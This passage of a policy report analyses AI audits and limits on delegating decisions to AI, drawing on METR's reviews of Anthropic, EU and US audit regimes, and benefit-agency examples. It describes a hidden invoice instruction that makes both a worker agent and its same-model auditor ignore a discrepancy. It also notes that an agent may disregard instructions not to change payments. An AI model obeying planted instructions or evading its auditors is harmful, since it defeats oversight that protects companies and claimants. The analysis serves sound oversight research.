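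Their main example is an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery notes. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent ignore a discrepancy. If the internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent built on the same model, the hidden instruction may make both agents ignore it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the size of this problem with a method from reliability engineering. Suppose the first agent sees 10,000 faulty invoices and misses 1,000. They assume that 90 per cent of these misses come from weaknesses the two agents share, so the second agent also misses 900 of them. It catches about 99 of the other 100. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60 per cent of what it catches, which leaves 59 reported faults, or 5.9 per cent of those the first agent missed.

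If the second agent uses another vendor's model, the assumed number of shared misses falls to 460, and it catches about 509 faults. This assumption comes from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between the mistakes of any two judges, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.3, so adding more of them is a poor way to make an audit reliable.

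In the model, changing the auditor's technology can also matter more than changing who employs the auditor. An outside firm that uses the same model family as the system it audits, with tamper-evident logs, reports 8.9 per cent of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different technology and the best evidence reports 51.6 per cent. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements of real audits. When Ghanem and Al-Bander vary the two assumptions behind the 5.9 per cent figure, it ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The figures also leave out faults that human auditors would find by themselves, so they are not a reason to avoid hiring an outside firm.

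On these scales, an Illinois auditor gets 2 for who audits, because it is an outside organisation that the developer pays. If it relies on the developer's ordinary logs, it gets 1 for evidence. It gets 3 for shared technology if its staff check the files themselves, because they share no components with the model. If they use the developer's model to search a million transcripts for signs of danger, that grade could fall to 0. The overall grade is therefore 1 at best.

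A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would get the same grades. It would get 2 for who audits because the government would license it, but the developer would still choose and pay it. It would get 1 for evidence unless the department's rules required something better than ordinary logs. Legislators could raise both arrangements to an overall 2 by requiring developers to sign their test logs and lodge a digital fingerprint of them with an outside body, provided the auditors avoided shared technology.

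The scales measure the independence of the audit and the integrity of its evidence, not whether the auditor asked a useful question, so a verifier with access to systems scores no higher than an auditor who might see only files. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit would mean only "well-attested irrelevance". An authentic record can also be incomplete. They describe a verification company that had to exclude 82 public addresses from its own data because its readings might be partial, 74 of them because the reading had stopped exactly at the size limit. They want auditors to state what each important record covers and leaves out.

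Ghanem and Al-Bander grade notified bodies under Article 43 as 3 on the scale for who audits, but a provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so by their own definition the grade should be 2. A single overall grade can also mislead. The internal team in their example gets 1 overall, but in their model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on every scale, which is their provisional minimum for high-risk systems. An audit report should therefore give all three grades, and regulators shouldn't use the lowest as a pass mark until someone has tested the method on real audits.

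### Compliance or adequacy

Supporters of compliance audits can argue that an auditor should apply rules, not write them. Two competent auditors should agree on whether testers used all 100 networks, because that is a question of fact, but experts may disagree on whether 100 networks are enough, which is a matter of judgement. If unelected private auditors decide such matters of judgement, they also decide how much risk the public must bear.

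Compliance audits give developers a reason to promise little. An auditor may have to report a deviation if a developer promises to test on 100 networks and manages only 95 because of a technical fault, while a developer that promises only "appropriate testing" and uses ten networks gets a clean report. The Illinois audit does little to prevent this, because the recommendations it calls for concern how the developer can comply better, not whether its framework is any good.

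Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge adequacy by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Unlike Article 9 of the AI Act, this provides a standard, but it could be a very lenient one. If a developer expects its model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk until the probability of catastrophe reaches 20 per cent, which few people would accept. The test also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the benefits, which may be even harder to check than the risks.

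Verifiers might also differ in strictness, and developers would then prefer lenient ones. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it may take a long time to notice the lenience. An approved model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 per cent chance of causing none in ten years. The department would therefore have to examine verifiers' reasoning and near misses instead of waiting for disasters. The bill would let it order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, which is probably the best safeguard against lenience.

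Supporters of compliance audits have a good answer to vague promises, which is that regulators can specify what the promises must contain. The FRONTIER Act would require the department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. If those requirements specified how many attempts a model must have in a test, a compliance audit would catch the developer in the example, and an official answerable to elected politicians would have set the standard.

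Rules of this kind will always lag behind new models, though, so someone also has to ask whether following them is enough. The bill sensibly requires a check of compliance for every large developer and a judgement of adequacy for the few whose mistakes could do the most damage, but its definition of adequacy needs work.

### Cost, scarce auditors and missing standards

Cost is a strong objection to outside audits of small companies but a weak one for the largest. If an outside audit of a hiring tool cost €50,000, a start-up with yearly revenue of €1 million would spend 5 per cent of that revenue on it. A far more thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost $5 million, or 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers. A company just large enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act spends on average over $3 billion a year on AI development, and even a $20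 million assessment would add less than 1 per cent to that. Small providers could share some costs, for instance by having one body test a model that many of them build on, although each would still have to test its own product.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Many of these people work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to. If only three firms are qualified and two have advised a developer on its framework, the developer can hire the third or choose a firm that would be checking its own advice, which the Illinois law doesn't expressly forbid.

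The FRONTIER Act would address the shortage partly by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. Verifiers could subcontract specialised tasks, such as testing for help with biological weapons, but would remain responsible for the result. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Illinois has a fixed starting date, which puts more pressure on developers to find auditors but could lead them to hire inexperienced ones.

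Auditors can also use AI to do more with fewer people, though this makes the problem of shared blind spots worse. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. Long-established accounting firms have not solved this problem, so new AI audit firms should not assume that they have solved it themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI gather evidence but require that a named person sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

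Critics can also object that Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" when there is little agreement on how to audit a frontier model. Existing standards can help auditors plan an audit, sample records and document findings, but they don't specify how many attempts a model should have at breaking into a network, so two auditors could follow the same standard and test the same model very differently.

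This is a reason to read the first reports cautiously, but not to delay them until the standards are complete. Auditors and regulators will find it easier to write a good standard after they have seen several audits and their mistakes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would also show auditors where they lack methods or access. The Illinois law requires each report to describe its methodology and the information the auditor reviewed. If developers don't redact too much of this, outsiders will be able to compare the audits and see which questions an auditor never asked.

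## Evidence on whether audits work

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, so evidence on whether audits work has to come from elsewhere. The most useful sources are New York City's law on hiring tools, the EU's rules for large online platforms, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, and several reviews of one AI developer. An audit can fail because the auditor reports something false or because nobody acts on a true report, and only the Indian experiment measured both kinds of failure.

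### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the group with the highest share selected. Suppose the supermarket's 4,000 applicants are half women and half men, and the tool selects 240 women (12 per cent) and 360 men (18 per cent). The ratio for women is 0.67. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

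The law also leaves auditors a lot of freedom. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain periods if it discloses this. If the tool selected 90 women and 210 men in spring, and 150 of each in autumn, an audit of autumn alone would report a perfect ratio of 1.

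The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would miss a tool that wrongly rejects people over 50. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of groups and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They collected published audits while building software to help employers comply with it.

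The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish its audit.

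The study by Wright and colleagues can't show whether the 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such software. Others may use it but consider it exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Since 18 of the 391 employers complied, the compliance rate would be 90 per cent if only 20 used a covered tool, and 9 per cent if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer.

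The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. City officials had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases that the city had missed. These figures can't show how common violations are, because a potential case is not a proven violation, one company may account for several, and 32 companies are too few for an estimate. But if two teams disagree this much, a clean result from the city's team is very weak evidence that a company complies.

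DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says officials had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Employers that ignored the law were therefore harder to catch than those that complied badly. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

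The city could make missing audits much more informative by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool and, if it thinks its tool is exempt, why. Officials would then have a list of employers that owe an audit, and they could punish a false declaration more easily than a failure to report anything.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services (Article 34) and reduce them (Article 35). Under Article 37, they must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. These audits are the closest parallel to audits of frontier developers, because the auditor must examine a company's own assessment of risks that are hard to measure, and the company chooses the auditor.

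Nineteen providers published the first audits at the end of 2024. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, compared the auditors' opinions in the first two years:

| Opinion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement. The platforms may well have complied better in the second year, but the figures would also improve if auditors became more lenient or companies replaced strict auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced FTI Consulting with another firm, BDO, after FTI was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients.

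Suppose auditors gave 1,000 opinions each year, and 30 of the 110 negative ones in the first year concerned a single company. If that company then hired a new auditor that gave it only 5 negative opinions, the negative share would fall from 11 to 8.5 per cent, even if no platform had changed anything. That fall of 2.5 points is half of the drop in the table. The example doesn't show that BDO was lenient, but it shows why a regulator should check who gave the opinions before reading the trend as progress.

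DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the audits had gaps in coverage and that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* finds that, on Articles 34 and 35, auditors check whether the company has processes and policies. A platform could satisfy such a check by holding a well-documented monthly meeting about risks to teenagers, even if nobody had measured how often its recommendations led teenagers to posts about self-harm.

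The auditors have a partial defence. The law doesn't say how much systemic risk is too much, and KPMG notes that investigations by the European Commission limited the overall conclusions auditors could reach. A private firm may reasonably hesitate to give an opinion while officials are still investigating. But an independent opinion would be most valuable on the duties under investigation, and FTI Consulting did give unfavourable findings on some of them.

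Researchers who read the reports were mostly disappointed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* finds that the first assessments and audits largely neglected the role of platform design and were vague about data, metrics and methods. Researchers also lacked access to the data needed to check the companies' conclusions. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that regulators were also too accepting, and that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national authorities, needs to examine the platforms' assessments more critically.

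This is good evidence that the published reports were of little use to outsiders, but weaker evidence about the audits themselves, because an auditor may have persuaded a platform to fix a problem and not described it in public.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have auditors measure their pollution. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants:

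- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the real figure was. For particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), they reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, although 59 per cent did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

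The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They probably cleaned up because accurate reports exposed them to penalties. If the regulator had ignored the reports, greater honesty from auditors might not have reduced pollution at all.

Because the experimenters assigned plants at random, this is much stronger evidence about cause and effect than anything from New York or the EU. However, they introduced most of the changes together, so the results can't show how much was due to assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements, or whether a law that adopted only one of these would work.

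AI audits would have almost the same conflict of interest, because most developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. Repeated measurements are also well suited to checking audits of hiring tools, because an authority can rerun an auditor's tests. Suppose an auditor reports 50 test results and falsifies 10 of them. If officials repeat 10 of the 50 tests, chosen at random, they have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one with a falsified result. Honest results also vary a little when tests are repeated, so officials would have to allow for that variation before accusing an auditor.

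The parallel is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody can measure the probability that a frontier model will cause a disaster the way a technician can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Officials could still repeat the tests behind the company's argument, such as tests of how often a filter blocks harmful requests. They could also plant known faults in a practice system and see which auditors find them. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult too, because very few people can competently audit a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had many auditors to choose from.

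### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The reviews of Anthropic by the non-profit evaluator METR are the most detailed public evidence of what outside experts find at a frontier developer. The reviews differ mainly in how much METR could see.

In May 2026, a review by METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and how little detail they asked for, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

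Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its threat modelling is sufficient. This helps a reviewer identify which step fails. In another section, Claude reviews the assessment. A model that reviews the case for its own safety would get the lowest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for shared technology.

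Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined those claims for METR in October. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without testing its models. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

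METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but did not accept much of the argument for it.

For the November assessment, METR had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

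The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but said this figure was substantially uncertain.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is plausible, since a description of what made research faster could help a rival do the same. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but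 they can't check the reasoning behind the central estimate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what access can reveal. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research from AI at less than twofold. The version that METR read gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement could be accurate and still not tell readers how close the company was to the twofold threshold.

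A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that METR's work prompted the announcement.

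METR could not determine how far gains on benchmarks carry over to less tidy work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor with a legal right to that information could have insisted on receiving it.

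METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, so an evaluator can depend on the company it evaluates even when it accepts no fee.

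### Which design features have support

Drawing on the Gujarat experiment, a legislator could have someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditors, and have someone else repeat part of the auditors' work. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act stops companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. The bill's power to order extra assessments comes fairly close to providing for repeat checks.

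The evidence from New York supports keeping a complete list of the companies that must have an audit. The list costs little compared with the audits, and without it an authority mostly inspects companies that have already come forward.

METR's reviews support giving auditors private information, because in both October and November that information changed what METR could say about Anthropic's public account. They don't show how much access is enough. The May and October reviews found serious weaknesses largely through careful reading of documents, which takes far fewer resources than placing staff inside a company for eleven weeks. All the reviews involve one evaluator and one developer that volunteered, and a less willing developer might make the same access much less useful.

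There is less evidence for publishing audit reports than its advocates often assume. The theory is that customers, journalists and researchers will read the reports and put pressure on companies. But the students in New York found few reports to read, and the published platform audits were often too vague to compare. Better reports might have more effect, but that is unproven. Licensing verifiers, limiting their liability and banning fees that depend on results are also untested for AI. They may be sensible, but none of the evidence from New York, the EU or Anthropic measures whether an audit reduced harm.

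### Language models as assessors

Auditors are scarce and assessments are expensive, so companies and regulators are interested in having language models check compliance. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one system under the AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. It introduces the first open test of how well language models assess compliance.

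The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to write 120 extracts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. They tried to make about two thirds of the extracts break one of five articles of the Act, including Article 9 on risk management. Three people with legal training then rated each extract from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Ten language models did the same, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median human rating.

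Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. It came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. The results for some of the other models show that a single score can hide an important weakness:

| Model | Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | Agreement on ranking (1 is perfect) | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.46 |
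| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.15 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.19 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.74 |

GPT-4o ranked the files about as well as GPT-5 but rated them too highly. An authority could have used it to choose which files to read first, since rating every file too highly hardly changes their order, but it would have been a poor choice for deciding which files pass. The smaller o3 mini was even worse, rating 54 per cent of extracts higher than the experts did and only 2 per cent lower. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its ratings were less inflated, but it did worse on the other measures.

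Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that AI judges tend to prefer text they might have written themselves. This preference can't fully explain the generous scores. An OpenAI model wrote the extracts, and the two most generous models in the table are also OpenAI's, but so are GPT-5 and o3, which were slightly too strict.

The experts often disagreed. On one credit-scoring file, two thought compliance with Article 9 was very probable and the third thought it very improbable. Their agreement was moderate (0.65, where 1 is perfect), which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Newer models would probably score higher than those in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025, but even a perfect score would only show that a model matched the median judgment of three experts.

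A larger limitation is that the models read only documents. If a provider falsely claims that its hiring tool has the same error rate for all ages, a model that sees only the file cannot detect the error. The extracts were also invented, because providers publish hardly any real files, and each covered a single article. A real file may be hundreds of pages long and contradict itself in places.

Using several models from different companies might catch more mistakes, but probably fewer than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because some problems are hard for everyone. AI assessors might likewise all miss the same subtle flaw in a risk assessment.

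Providers will also have access to these models. A provider could run its draft file through the model the authority is likely to use, rewrite the passages that scored badly, and repeat until the file passed, without changing the product. The authority could make this less worthwhile by having the model compare the file with raw test logs and having people rerun some of the tests.

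## Limits on what AI systems may be delegated

Suppose the disability benefits agency's tool passes its assessment and an honest auditor confirms the result. The agency now knows how often the tool is wrong, but it still has to decide whether the tool may refuse a claim without a caseworker. A delegation limit, an explicit statement of decisions or actions that nobody may hand to an AI system, would settle this. A decision that such a limit keeps for a human is called a reserved decision.

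*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that delegating transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. The agency gives away very little when the tool finds a page in a medical record, but when the tool refuses a claim, it is using the agency's power over someone's income.

People often confuse five arrangements that restrict AI systems:

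| Arrangement | What it settles | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Nobody may use AI for this purpose | No software scores claimants on their social behaviour |
| Reserved decision | Software may help, but a person decides | Only a caseworker refuses a claim |
| Duty of human oversight | People can monitor, correct and stop the system | A manager can suspend the tool |
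| Operating area | Where, when or for which cases the system may work | The tool doesn't handle fluctuating conditions |
| Limit on tools and permissions | What the system is technically able to do | The tool can read medical records but can't change payments |

Bans on AI uses and rules that reserve decisions for people are delegation limits in the strict sense. A duty of human oversight is not, because software can still make the decision while a person watches. Restrictions on where a system may operate and what it may do can enforce a delegation limit, but an organisation may also adopt them for other reasons, such as security.

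### Bans on a use

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring, in which an organisation judges people by their social behaviour and then, for example, treats them badly in an unrelated setting. Human involvement does not make a banned use lawful, even if an official carefully reviews every social score.

The ban on sexual imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is harder to apply. Orrick says it covers both systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make them because they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Suppose a company sells an image generator for advertising, and users discover that a short instruction makes it undress people in photographs. The company could avoid the ban by adding a filter that works, so whether the ban applies depends partly on how good the filter is, which someone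 has to test. Lawyers could argue about whether a filter that stops 99 in 100 such requests is "effective", although avoiding arguments about degree is one of the main reasons to have a ban.

### Reserved decisions

If only a caseworker may refuse a claim, the tool can still search the medical records and propose a level of disability. Three of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list can help the agency choose which decisions to reserve for caseworkers: how serious a failure would be, whether it can be undone, and how easily someone can check the result. Refusing a disability claim is a poor candidate for delegation because the claimant loses income, a successful appeal takes nine months, and the right answer is hard to establish for an illness that comes and goes. Sorting the claimant's letters by date is more suitable, since mistakes would be minor and easy to find and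 correct.

The Article 5 rule on predicting crime is hard to classify as either a ban or a reserved decision. It bans software that uses only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. It allows software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A police force could use the same product in either way. Although the rule is written as a ban, for the officer it works much like a reserved decision, because a person has to start from the facts before the software may contribute.

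### Duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

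Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with stricter conditions for health data. A parliament could therefore allow automated decisions on disability benefits if it provided suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

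The word "solely" can make it hard to tell oversight from a reserved decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use when deciding whether to make loans. Formally, a lender's employee makes the decision, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to the benefits agency. If caseworkers nearly always accept the level of disability the tool proposes, a court might find that the decisions are automated, even if the agency's procedures assign them to caseworkers.

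### Operating areas

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The restriction doesn't cover city streets.

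Restricting a system to an operating area is useful when it performs well on average but poorly in some situations. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but an overall crash rate can't show whether the cars recognise a closed freeway lane. The benefits agency's tool has an error rate four times as high for claimants with fluctuating conditions as for others. Excluding those claims would also restrict the tool to an operating area.

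The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo says it will continue freeway testing with trained specialists (EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026)). The same software may therefore control the same car on the same freeway if a specialist supervises it. This restriction is hard to classify as either a limit on operating area or a requirement for human oversight, and the answer depends on whether the specialist can act in time. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 58 metres in the two seconds a person might need to notice a problem and take the wheel.

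### Tools and permissions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use AI agents. The framework distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions open to it, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can only read files but chooses which ones has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy.

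The framework recommends three kinds of limit. An organisation can give an agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow a fixed procedure, and limit the damage it could do, for instance by running it in an isolated environment. IMDA prefers limits that the agent can't bypass. The benefits agency could write "never change a payment" in the tool's instructions, but the tool might not follow them. It is much safer to give the tool an account without permission to change payments. IMDA also suggests that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

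*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that software check an agent's permissions each time it tries to use a tool, instead of once at the start. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which every important action was reliably traceable to a person, within what that person had delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It also found that limiting the combined effect of many actions remains an unsolved problem.

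An AI tool can act within its permissions and still bring about an outcome that was reserved for a person to decide. Suppose the agency doesn't let its tool refuse claims but does let it ask claimants for missing documents. Under the agency's rules, a claim closes if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. If the tool writes to 2,000 people and 5 per cent miss the deadline, 100 people lose their claims although no caseworker has refused any of them. A list of forbidden actions would not prevent this, because the tool was allowed to send every letter. The agency therefore has to define the reserved decision by its effect on the claimant.

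### Where a limit enters an assessment

An assessor could put the agency's limit in three places, and the choice determines what happens when the tool improves:

| Place | The agency's version | If the tool becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the intended purpose | The tool proposes a level of disability "for a caseworker to decide" | The limit stays until the provider changes the purpose and reassesses the tool |
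| Control | Caseworkers' review cuts wrongful refusals from 570 to 380 | The agency may drop the review if the risk is acceptable without it |
| Question before any scoring | "Which decisions will only a person take, whatever the error rate?" | The limit stays, because the error rate was never the reason for it |

A condition in the intended purpose binds the agency, because the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth. The agents have "no decision authority", and staff validate and approve the memos. However, a provider can easily write such a condition, and it may only shift blame to the customer. The provider should therefore treat approval of every case by a caseworker as foreseeable misuse, and estimate how often it happens.

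Dayos, an automation company, uses its limit on delegation as a risk control. IMDA reports that Dayos scored every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes, but Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve. This arrangement is sensible for IT requests, but it shows that a limit based on scores can change when the scores change.

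If the agency asks the question first, it designs the process around the answer and then assesses the risks that remain. It still has to score those risks, because a caseworker can also wrongly refuse a claim. The agency could also use all three places at once. The provider would state the purpose, the agency would reserve refusals for caseworkers before scoring anything, and the assessor would count caseworkers' review as a control only to the extent that it catches errors.

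### A clause for the benefits agency

The agency could put the following clause in the human oversight entry of its fundamental rights impact assessment:

> (1) Only a caseworker may refuse, reduce, suspend or end a disability benefit, or demand repayment of one. (2) The caseworker must record a level of disability, with reasons, before the software shows its own proposal. (3) The software may search medical records, propose a level of disability and ask for missing documents. Only a caseworker may close a claim for lack of a reply, and only after a caseworker has tried to reach the claimant. (4) The software's account must not have permission to change payments or send decision letters. (5) Each year an independent reviewer must plant 100 flawed and 100 sound proposals among fictitious claims. If caseworkers override fewer than 80 of the flawed proposals or more than 10 of the sound ones,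 the agency must stop showing proposals until it has corrected the problem. (6) The agency must record every breach of this clause, tell the claimant, and report it to the supervisory authority within ten working days. (7) The agency may change this clause only after publishing the change and the reasons for it.

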